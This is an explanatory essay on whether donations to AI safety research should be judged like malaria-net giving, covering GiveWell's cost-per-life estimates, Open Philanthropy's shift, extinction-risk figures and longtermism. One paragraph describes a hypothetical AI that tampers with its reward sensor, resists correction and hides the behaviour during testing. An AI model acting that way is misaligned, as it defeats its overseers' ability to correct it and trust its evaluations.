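# Should donations to AI safety research be treated differently from other effective giving?

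## What is effective giving, and how did AI safety become one of its causes?

Effective giving is the practice of donating where evidence and reasoning suggest the money will do the most good, whoever the beneficiaries are and wherever they live. It took shape in the late 2000s around a few organisations that compare charities by their results, and it overlaps with effective altruism, a wider movement whose members try to choose their careers and causes in the same way. Its best-known charity evaluator is GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in the United States in 2007. The standard example of a good gift is an insecticide-treated bed net, which protects a sleeping child from the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

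AI safety research is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including technical research, testing of models and research on policy. The advisers who tell donors about malaria nets now often tell them about AI safety research too. Its results are much harder to measure than those of nets, and a good deal of its money comes from people with stakes in AI companies. Donors disagree about whether it should be judged by the rules they apply to nets, so those rules are the place to start.

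### From trials of nets to a cost per life

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant ever, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys mosquito nets and works with partners who distribute them. The money will pay for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, which works out at about $4,100 per death averted. No one will be able to identify the people saved, and the figure comes from a series of estimates that starts with trials.

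GiveWell relies mainly on a 2018 review by Pryce and colleagues, who pooled 23 randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a net. Distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell uses that figure to estimate the reduction in deaths, adjusting for factors such as mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide.

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) traces a hypothetical $1 million grant in Uganda through to the deaths it would avert. Getting one net to a household costs $4.25, excluding the government's in-kind contributions. Households use 63% of the nets, 1.8 people sleep under each one, and 17% of the population is under five, so covering one young child costs about $22. The grant therefore covers about 45,000 young children. Nets last about two years, so this provides roughly 89,000 child-years of protection. Without nets, malaria and associated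 causes would kill 0.64% of these children a year, or about 570 over the nets' life. GiveWell estimates that nets cut those deaths by 51%, averting about 290 deaths at $3,400 each.

GiveWell then makes upward and downward corrections. The largest downward correction, 32%, accounts for the possibility that other funders might have paid for some of the nets without GiveWell, and it brings the cost to about $5,000 per death averted. GiveWell also counts benefits other than survival. To compare these benefits, it assigns 116 units of value to averting the death of a child under five and 1 unit to doubling one person's consumption for a year. Higher earnings in later life make up 32% of the modelled benefit in Uganda, even after GiveWell discounts the studies behind them by 70%, and its researchers say they are nervous about relying so heavily on such speculative evidence.

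So the most familiar number in effective giving already contains value judgements and guesses. GiveWell (2017) acknowledges this. It gives cost-effectiveness more weight than any other single factor, but it also considers a charity's track record and the strength of the evidence. One reason for caution is that in 2011 its staff checked a published estimate of the kind they had relied on until then and found errors that had thrown it off by a factor of about 100.

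Malaria nets stand out because researchers can check their effects afterward. For the Congo grant, they compared nearby households on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that the campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths by amounts close to the earlier predictions. Considerable uncertainty remains. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a middle range of 5.4 to 20.8. Its bar for funding at the time was 6 times the benchmark.

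### What the next dollar does

Donors deciding where to give today need to consider the marginal dollar, the next dollar given, because its effect may differ from the average effect of the dollars before it. GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with an invented case. A charity can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. It can then spend another $2 million where malaria is milder and save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but saving a life costs a donor $5,000 before the first $1 million is raised and $8,000 afterwards.

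Counterfactual impact is the difference a gift makes compared with what would have happened without it. The Congo grant buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only 46 million additional ones. Without the grant, the Global Fund, a large international funder of programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets there. With the grant, GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend the same sum on delivery alone. The grant still makes a large difference, because roughly 16 of the country's 26 provinces would otherwise have had no mass campaign in those years.

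Effective givers also consider room for more funding, which is how much more money a charity or field can use well. A charity can run an excellent programme and still have no room for more funding. GiveWell once argued that Smile Train, a surgery charity, was short of surgeons, not money. It also concluded that the relief effort after Japan's 2011 earthquake had no room because the Japanese government could pay for everything. Malaria programmes in the Congo had plenty of room, partly because the Global Fund gives no single country more than 10% of its malaria money.

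### Choosing a cause

These methods compare one programme with another. They are less help to a donor who has not yet decided between malaria, prison reform and AI, and for that choice effective givers commonly use three tests. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. Coefficient Giving's *Abundance & Growth* lists the same three, with "importance" in place of scale. (Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety research.)

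80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the tests into a formula. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, credits Coefficient Giving with the original idea. In words, the formula runs:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

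The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose $100 million a year already goes to a problem, and doubling this would solve 1% of it. The next $100 million then buys 1% of the value of a full solution. If only $10 million a year went to the problem and doubling still solved 1%, that progress would cost a tenth as much. This is why effective givers care so much about how neglected a problem is. They expect the first donations to fund the best opportunities and later ones to achieve less.

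The formula is less exact than it looks. 80,000 Hours notes that a narrowly defined problem ("malaria") will tend to beat a broad one ("global health"), so anyone can raise a favourite cause's score by defining it more narrowly. Tractability is usually the hardest test to score. Past programmes supply some evidence for malaria, but the score for a problem that needs new techniques is mostly somebody's judgement. 80,000 Hours also uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On that basis, a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. The case for funding AI safety research relies heavily on this equivalence, which the case for malaria nets hardly needs.

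### What a gift to AI safety research buys

Donations to AI safety mostly pay for people's time, including the salaries of researchers at non-profit organisations and universities. They also pay for computing power, because experiments on AI models need expensive chips, and for specialists to test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Some of the money goes to training programmes that bring new people into the field, and some to policy research, such as how governments should respond to more capable systems.

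AI safety researchers work on technical problems such as one Karnofsky described in 2016. Developers train some AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward and learns to behave in whatever way raises it. In a video game, the reward is the score, and the system learns to play well. A more capable system acting in the real world might instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then prevent anyone from changing it back. Such a system could look safe in testing because the behaviour would appear only once it was capable enough. Researchers try to design training methods that do not lead to this behaviour.

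GiveWell distinguishes between outputs, such as nets delivered, and outcomes, such as lives saved. AI safety research has outputs too, such as papers, test results and trained researchers, but no body of randomised trials links these outputs to fewer catastrophes.

### The 2012 review

GiveWell took an early interest in AI but was unimpressed by the opportunity to donate. The first organisation it looked at was the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). GiveWell (2010) published a post whose author saw "enormous risks and upsides" in artificial intelligence and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

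Readers kept asking, and in 2012 Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, published a long review of the institute on LessWrong, a web forum that many of its supporters read. The institute expected that someone would eventually build a machine far more intelligent than humans. It thought the machine would pursue a fixed goal, and that almost any goal would lead to disaster unless the designers had made the machine "Friendly", meaning compatible with what humans want. The institute hoped to develop the theory that designers would need.

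Karnofsky had three main objections. First, he argued that even a design its makers believed to be Friendly would be extraordinarily dangerous, because a small error anywhere could be fatal and nobody would have tested the theory first. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90% even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the argument. Second, he thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He thought advanced AI might work the same way, and that this was both safer and more likely. Third, he thought the institute's forecast depended on too many specific things happening. More ordinary software might change the world so much beforehand that any theory written in 2012 would be useless.

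Much of the review was about the organisation itself. Karnofsky found few impressive endorsements, little published research and no clear goals for measuring its progress. He thought its staff and supporters believed they were more rational than other people but had little to show for it. The organisation had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Some supporters replied that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a gift. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of "Pascal's mugging", philosophers' name for arguments in which a huge imagined payoff outweighs any doubt about its probability. He pointed out that leading figures at the institute rejected it too. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were generally either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing.

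The advice not to donate applied to one organisation. In the same post, Karnofsky called reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those that might lead to human extinction, a relatively promising cause, and planned to investigate it. Donors set on the cause could put their money in a fund and wait for a better recipient. Because he had judged the cause separately from the charity, the later change of course was less abrupt than it looks.

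### The reversal of 2015 and 2016

The investigation was part of GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of giving, which became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Its main backer was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funded by Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund an AI safety grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Elon Musk supplied most of the money, and a panel of experts chose the recipients.

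In May 2016 AI risk became one of Open Philanthropy's major priorities. Karnofsky explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the three tests. On importance, he estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He expected its effects to be good on the whole, but thought people might misuse it or lose control of it in an accident, causing damage on a global scale.

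He judged the cause neglected because AI research was growing fast but very little of it dealt with these risks, and he knew of no other private funder giving on Musk's scale. His main doubt had long been tractability. Work on a technology decades away might be wasted, since future AI might look nothing like the AI of 2016. He became less doubtful because present-day methods were more likely to be relevant if there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some technical problems were already worth working on. He also thought that even if particular projects led nowhere, the money would increase the number of capable people thinking about the subject.

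Karnofsky had come to think the probabilities were not tiny, so he was not reviving the argument from tiny probabilities. Still, his 10% was the chance that the technology would arrive, which is very different from the chance that a given grant would prevent a disaster. He offered no estimate of lives saved per dollar, and he called the decision a risk worth taking.

Karnofsky (2016) returned to the subject that September in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had once guessed that AI experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, possibly including the distinction between tools and agents, but he stopped believing this as he got to know the field. He had also warmed to the ideas and people of effective altruism, and had reconsidered how much weight to put on metrics and feedback loops, which he had criticized the Singularity Institute for lacking four years earlier.

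That closeness to the movement could also count against the decision. Karnofsky himself listed the risk of an echo chamber, in which his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his views. Open Philanthropy had tried to correct for this by asking 35 AI researchers for their opinions, making a particular effort to reach sceptics. It had 25 conversations and met less opposition than it expected, but a few prominent researchers it thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky also warned that publicity about the risks could provoke hasty regulation, and that the whole effort might be futile.

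Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell in 2017, the year it made a large grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. Now called Coefficient Giving, it still funds both malaria prevention and AI safety research, mainly with Good Ventures' money. It supplied $212 million of the $276 million for nets in the Congo, and it has raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it describes as a one-off surge. The two causes therefore share a principal donor, and one organisation makes many of the decisions about how much each receives.

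### Four meanings of "treated differently"

People who want donations to AI safety research treated differently from other effective giving may mean any of four things, and a donor can accept one without the others.

Treating AI safety donations differently may mean applying a different standard of evidence. GiveWell usually starts from the results of randomised trials and adjusts them. Karnofsky's 2016 decision followed what Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously. A donor could apply the trial-based standard to bed nets and the looser one to AI safety, or hold both causes to the same standard.

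Treating AI safety donations differently may mean giving them a separate budget. A donor would set aside a fixed share for AI safety research and compare safety grants only with one another, not with bed nets. One rationale is worldview diversification, which means dividing a giving budget among several plausible moral and empirical outlooks instead of backing only the most likely one.

Another possibility is stricter rules on conflicts of interest, which are financial or personal stakes that could sway a judgement, whether or not they do. For example, an adviser might hold shares in a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) while recommending grants to people who test its products. Rules could require the adviser to disclose the shares or stand aside, but they would not settle how much money the field should get.

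Finally, some people use "treated differently" to mean that AI safety research would not count as effective giving, and evaluators would leave it off their lists. People could still donate to it, as they do to museums or political parties, but without the claim that it can do as much good as malaria nets. GiveWell also left out the Singularity Institute before it set up GiveWell Labs, but for a different reason. It was concentrating on areas such as international aid, and the institute fell outside that scope.

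## Which saves more lives per dollar, AI safety research or malaria prevention?

Some donors think AI safety research needs no special standard of evidence, because it beats malaria nets on GiveWell's own measure, lives saved per dollar. They make this case without counting future generations. Human extinction would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, so even a slight reduction in its probability would save many lives in expectation. The calculation is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use.

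### The break-even point

Suppose donors spend $1 billion on AI safety research and this lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.99%. One ten-thousandth of 8 billion is 800,000, so the money saves 800,000 expected lives at $1,250 each. If it lowers the chance by only 0.001 points, it saves 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each. The general rule is:

cost per expected life = dollars spent ÷ (people alive × cut in the probability of extinction)

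For the money GiveWell directed between 2022 and 2024, its *Our Top Charities* estimates an average cost per life saved of $5,500 with mosquito nets and $4,000 with seasonal medicine that protects young children from malaria. To match the nets, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.0023 percentage points, or one chance in 44,000, and to match the medicine, by about 0.0031 points. The malaria estimates are roughly consistent with GiveWell (2026), which expects the $427 million it directed in its 2025 year to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 each, although some of that money went to programmes with other aims.

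| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0031 points | 250,000 | $4,000 (same as malaria medicine) |
| 0.0023 points | 182,000 | $5,500 (same as nets) |
| 0.001 points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

Effective altruists call a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk a microdoom, and the last row of the table shows one microdoom. A donor who would otherwise buy nets should be willing to pay up to $44 million for it, because saving 8,000 lives with nets costs that much at $5,500 each. People often use the unit for existential catastrophe in general, which includes futures where humans survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. In those cases, 8,000 overstates the number of lives saved.

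Malaria charities could probably absorb $1 billion. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) puts the charity's capacity for new funding at $4 billion to $5 billion over six years. But the cost of saving a life may rise. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had committed a total of $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028, and acknowledged that more funding lowers the cost-effectiveness of the marginal grant. If saving the next life cost $8,000, AI safety research would need to cut the risk by only 0.0016 percentage points per $1 billion to save as many lives per dollar.

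Counting years of life instead of lives, by contrast, raises the break-even point. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that each person would lose 32.5 years on average to extinction, since the average person alive was then 38 and could expect to reach about 70. A small child who escapes malaria might live another 60 years. On that basis, $1 billion for AI safety has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points to match malaria nets, nearly twice as much as before. None of these adjustments changes the order of magnitude of the break-even point.

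### How large is the risk?

Donations can't remove more risk than exists, so the next input is the probability that AI will cause extinction. The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results Ezra Karger and colleagues published in 2023. The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and 80 specialists. After the two groups debated, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the specialists put it at 3%. The groups disagreed more on this question than on any other in the tournament.

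AI researchers have given higher figures, though to a broader question. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Some of the probability covers futures in which people lose power but stay alive, and that part should be left out when counting deaths. If only a tenth of existential catastrophes killed everyone, a 5% answer would amount to a 0.5% chance of extinction, close to the superforecasters' estimate.

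More recent figures have not narrowed the range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026. It also lists estimates from prominent individuals, ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Such lists are not very reliable. *The Economics of p(doom)* has Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has him at 10–20% and warns that many experts give no time frame and mean different things by "doom".

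Informed people disagree widely about the risk of human extinction from AI. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. This gives advocates of AI safety some reason to discount the low estimates, but less than it seems to, because people who are already worried are also the most likely to read the literature. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that had answers within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

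For a donor, what matters is how much of the risk $1 billion would have to remove to match nets at $5,500 a life.

| Estimate of the risk from AI | Share of it that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (a scenario for LeCun's view) | 23% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.6% |
| 3% (tournament specialists) | 0.08% |
| 5% (Metaculus; median AI researcher) | 0.05% |
| 16.2% (mean of AI researchers) | 0.01% |

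If LeCun is right, malaria nets save more lives per dollar. On every other estimate in the table, AI safety research would need to remove only a small share of the risk to save more lives than nets. Even on the superforecasters' low estimate, it would do so if $1 billion could remove 1% of the risk.

### How much does a dollar lower it?

No study measures how much AI safety research reduces the risk of extinction. Researchers can't run a trial as they did for bed nets, because there is only one world to run it on, and if people do not go extinct, nobody can tell whether a particular piece of research was the reason. Donors can judge safety grants in other ways, but none of them yields a probability, so anyone who wants a number has to rely on judgement.

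A student at the University of Pennsylvania did this openly in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a calculation meant to help with choosing a career. It starts with a deliberately low 0.75% risk of catastrophe, then assumes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of the remaining risk. The student took this assumption from a web forum comment that suggested 5–10%, and admitted to having no better source.

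These inputs also yield a cost per life saved. The student put the total research effort at roughly 15,000 researcher-years. If a researcher-year costs $200,000, which is a guess, doubling that total costs $3 billion. Removing 5% of a 0.75% risk lowers it by 0.0375 percentage points, which saves 3 million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each. That is more than five times as cost-effective as nets. If each doubling removes 1% of the risk instead of 5%, the cost per life rises to $5,000 and the two causes are about level. At 0.5%, it is $10,000 and nets are better. I know of no evidence that would let a donor choose between these three percentages.

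The student's main estimate was much more favourable to AI safety, with one early-career researcher doing as much good as a donor who gives GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year. But the student assumed the researcher would protect about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born, and lowered the estimated value of health charities to account for the possible effects of advanced AI. Counting only people alive today reduces the figure to about $450,000 a year, much closer to the cost of employing a researcher. A commenter found that correcting one of the risk estimates shifted the result back towards AI safety.

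Models that work in microdooms have the same weakness, because they assume a total reduction in risk and then divide it among the people in the field. One assumes that expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, so each recruit averts about 10 microdooms. Another assumes that the first 350 people are already cutting it by 10 points, an average of 286 microdooms each. Both results are enormous by GiveWell's standards, but both depend on the assumed 10 points.

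*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low estimate in which a researcher needs a year of work to save one life and a middle estimate in which five minutes is enough, a difference of a factor of about 24,000. The middle estimate assumes six times as many years of life at stake, a quarter as many researchers to share the credit, and a quarter of the time in which to do the work. It also raises one probability from 1% to 5% and the other from 1% to 50%, and this last change accounts for more of the gap than any other.

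Effective altruist groups sometimes pass such figures on to donors without showing how they were calculated. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Safety* quotes a range of $1.06 to $1,200 per expected life saved and concludes that giving to AI safety could be 4 to 4,480 times as effective as giving to GiveWell's top charities, which it prices at $4,500 a life. (Dividing $4,500 by $1.06 gives about 4,245.) If the range counts only people alive today, $1,200 a life means that $1 billion cuts the risk by about 0.01 percentage points, which is conceivable. At $1.06 a life, $1 billion would cut it by almost 12 percentage points. That is more than twice the total risk Metaculus users estimate, so donors should ignore the lower figure.

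Other estimates that count only people now alive are far less favourable. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis estimated that reducing existential risk in general costs an average of $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. At 32.5 years per person, the average is roughly $300,000 a life, more than 50 times the cost of saving a life with nets. Lewis still thought the result supported reducing existential risk, because the paper was meant to answer people who believed that preventing extinction mattered only for the sake of future generations, not to show that it saves lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities.

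The same distinction applies to a much-quoted argument by the economist Charles Jones. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the US government generally values a life at $10 million when it sets safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per head. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP on reducing the risk. A commenter on that post objected that GiveWell's charities save lives for about $5,000 each, or 1/2,000 of the government's figure. The objection is fair for donors. Even if a government is right to spend heavily on protecting its citizens at $10 million a life, a donor who can save a life for $5,500 should expect each dollar to do much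 more.

Most of these calculations also leave out the chance that safety research does harm. Some critics within effective altruism believe that past safety work made AI products easier to sell and so sped up their development. If there is a 10% chance that a project raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, the expected benefit falls by a fifth. If harm and benefit are equally likely and equally large, the expected benefit is zero. Rethink Priorities, a research group, includes the chance of harm in a model that compares causes. The model's default settings give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and a 30% chance that any effect it does have is harmful.

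### Do these sums reward optimistic guesses?

Even an unbiased donor can go wrong by choosing the option with the highest estimate. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest is more likely than the others to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The problem is worst when some estimates are much less certain than others, because the less certain ones can be too high by a larger amount.

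*The best cause will disappoint you* demonstrates the effect with 30 imaginary charities. Half have well-grounded estimates, and half have speculative estimates with errors four times as large. The two groups are equally good on average. Over 10,000 simulated rounds, a donor who always picked the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and was usually wrong to do so. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

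Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what the donor would have expected before seeing it. The weight to put on the estimate is:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In the simulation, the charities' true values have a spread of 100 lives. The grounded estimates have errors with a spread of 50, so they get a weight of 0.8. The speculative estimates have errors with a spread of 200, so they get a weight of 0.2. Since the starting expectation is zero, a speculative charity's estimate has to be four times as high as a grounded one's for the two to rank equally. The simulated donor did better with this correction than under any of the simpler rules.

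Estimates of the value of AI safety grants are hard to discount correctly because nobody knows how much the grants' true values vary or how large the errors in the estimates tend to be. If the grants differ enormously in value, the estimates deserve a smaller discount than the size of the errors alone would suggest. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that effective altruists should still be very concerned about the curse, since they have looked at many causes and are often hugely uncertain about the ones they picked.

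Karnofsky had made a similar argument years before taking up AI, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The post criticized, among others, the argument from tiny probabilities that Karnofsky rejected again in the 2012 review. Karnofsky compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second, because three reviews are weak evidence.

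The mathematics came from Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Suppose that, in a donor's experience, the value of a good deed centres on 0 with a spread of 1. A charity then claims that a gift is worth X, but the error in that claim also has a spread of X. After correcting for past experience, the donor should expect the gift to be worth X ÷ (X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. A claim of 2 shrinks to 0.4, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

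That result depends on assuming that enormous values almost never occur. Karnofsky noted that the same method also works on a scale of multiples, where such values are less surprising and the result depends on the donor's starting assumption. Suppose an estimate that AI safety research is 100 times as good as nets could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, and that causes typically differ from one another by a factor of 10. A donor who starts by assuming that AI safety is about as good as nets will conclude that it is 2.5 times as good. Using the same evidence and formula, a donor who starts by assuming that it resembles an ordinary charity, a hundredth as good as nets, will conclude that it is about a sixteenth as good. Karnofsky conceded that it was unclear which charities should be used to set the starting point, and it is even less clear for AI safety.

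GiveWell deals with the problem less formally, by discounting each input its researchers distrust. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, from December 2023, describes the method. The researchers take the trials of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. For deworming, where a single trial found a surprisingly large effect on adult income, they keep only 13% of the effect. They admit they don't know whether such adjustments make their estimates more accurate. *The best cause will disappoint you* questions whether the adjustments fully correct for the curse, because they treat each programme separately and ignore the effect of choosing among many.

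When GiveWell discounts the benefit of malaria prevention, it starts from a measured effect. No one has measured the benefit of doubling AI safety research, so a sceptic who assumes it is 1% instead of 5% is also relying on opinion.

### Can rough estimates still rank the two?

Defenders of these estimates reply that a donor only needs to know which gift is better, not what it costs to save a life. A commenter on *How we plan to approach uncertainty in our cost-effectiveness models* argued that the curse is not a serious problem for ranking as long as the best options lead by more than the typical error in the estimates. Similarly, a reader of *How much do you believe your results?* argued that if the best option really is ten standard deviations above the average, ordinary errors will rarely make another option rank higher.

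GiveWell says it rounds its estimated cost per life saved up to the nearest $500 because its models aren't precise enough to separate programmes a few hundred dollars apart. But it still thinks cost-effectiveness estimates are useful for identifying large differences. By the same reasoning, a donor can be confident that giving to malaria nets saves more lives than giving to an opera house, even without knowing exactly how many lives the nets save.

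The reply is sound, but it only works if the gap is larger than the likely error, which here is huge. GiveWell found that a published estimate for deworming was wrong by a factor of about 100, even though researchers had studied deworming in trials. Estimates for AI safety multiply several guesses together, so their errors also multiply and can be as extreme as any true differences. The student's inputs give AI safety a fivefold advantage over nets, which is well within that margin. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers to poor people because the uncertainty about AI safety research is so much greater.

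These estimates don't put either cause ahead, but they show that AI safety research can compete even if future generations aren't counted. A donor who thinks the risk is 5% needs to believe only that $1 billion would remove 1/2,000 of that risk. Whether it would is a judgement about the research itself, and a donor who isn't willing to make that judgement has good reason to buy nets. Alexander Berger, who has to divide money between the two causes as head of Coefficient Giving, commented on *The best cause will disappoint you*. Berger called the curse an issue for Coefficient Giving too, and one of many reasons for continuing to find worldview diversification attractive.

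## Does the case for AI safety depend on people not yet born?

Many supporters of AI safety research think the comparison with malaria nets has so far left out almost everyone who matters, because it hasn't counted future generations. Extinction would kill 8 billion people and prevent all later generations from existing, and those generations could include vastly more people than are alive today. If their lives count, even a tiny cut in the risk is worth a great deal.

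The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the best-known version of this argument in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that the most important thing about our actions today is their effect on the far future, roughly everything more than a century away.

### How future people change the sum

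Greaves and MacAskill begin by estimating how many people might live. Their most cautious estimate is 100 trillion, which assumes Earth supports 10 billion lives a century for a million years. A second estimate of 10^18 allows for a very small chance that people settle the solar system. Their main estimate is 10^24, because humanity might spread through the galaxy or create conscious digital minds. Unlikely futures dominate such totals. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way would by itself add 10^32 expected lives.

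They then turn to AI and admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on cost-effectiveness. Expert estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe mostly fall between 1% and 10%, but they deliberately assume only 0.1% over the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. On these assumptions, $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points.

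If only people alive today count, a cut of that size costs $12,500 per expected life, and nets save more lives for the money. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, the same $1 billion saves a billion expected lives, at $1 each. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives, while $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives on the cautious estimate, a million on the second and a trillion on the main one. The research is no more effective when future people are counted, but at least 12,500 times as many people stand to benefit.

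Greaves and MacAskill argue that a gift today could matter in a million years, even though the effects of most actions fade, because some states of the world last. Human extinction would be permanent, and a humanity that survives the present dangers may continue for a very long time. They think the argument also applies to small donors. A gift of $10,000 should do about a hundred-thousandth as much good as $1 billion, or slightly more if the best projects get funded first.

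One weakness of the argument is that it depends on counting future lives as much as present ones. With a discount of 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now would count for about 1/21,000 of a life today. Most moral philosophers reject discounting people merely because they will be born later, but economists are more divided. The argument also assumes that the world spends very little on reducing these risks, and Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure it would still hold if 10% of global GDP already went to that work. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, conclude that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism.

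Strong longtermism also relies on the case for AI safety more than it first appears to. On the cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, and $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves 0.02. Both figures are lower than for bed nets. Of the three causes, only AI safety still does better than nets, and its estimate has the least evidence behind it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that doubts about the danger from AI weaken the case for longtermism, and so make poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

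Greaves and MacAskill give example numbers for which their case fails. If the risk from AI were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives, even with 100 trillion people to come. They consider those numbers unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree.

### If every century is dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count in full and that donors should maximise expected value, but objects to the arithmetic. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) challenges a pair of beliefs that often go together: that the risk of existential catastrophe is very high, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The philosopher Toby Ord holds both, and puts the risk this century at one in six.

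Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance of surviving two, an 11% chance of surviving ten and about a 1% chance of surviving twenty. Adding up these chances for all future centuries gives an expected future of only four centuries. The general formula, where r is the risk per century, is:

expected centuries = (1 − r) ÷ r

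If donors eliminated all of this century's risk but couldn't affect later risks, the expected future would grow from four centuries to five, because the next century would be just as dangerous. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would add a tenth of a century. That is still a lot of human life, but far less than 100 trillion lives.

If the risk is only 0.1% per century, the expected future is 999 centuries long, so there is far more to protect. The same percentage-point cut in risk is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. People who argue for safety work by stressing how dangerous the future will be may therefore weaken the longtermist case.

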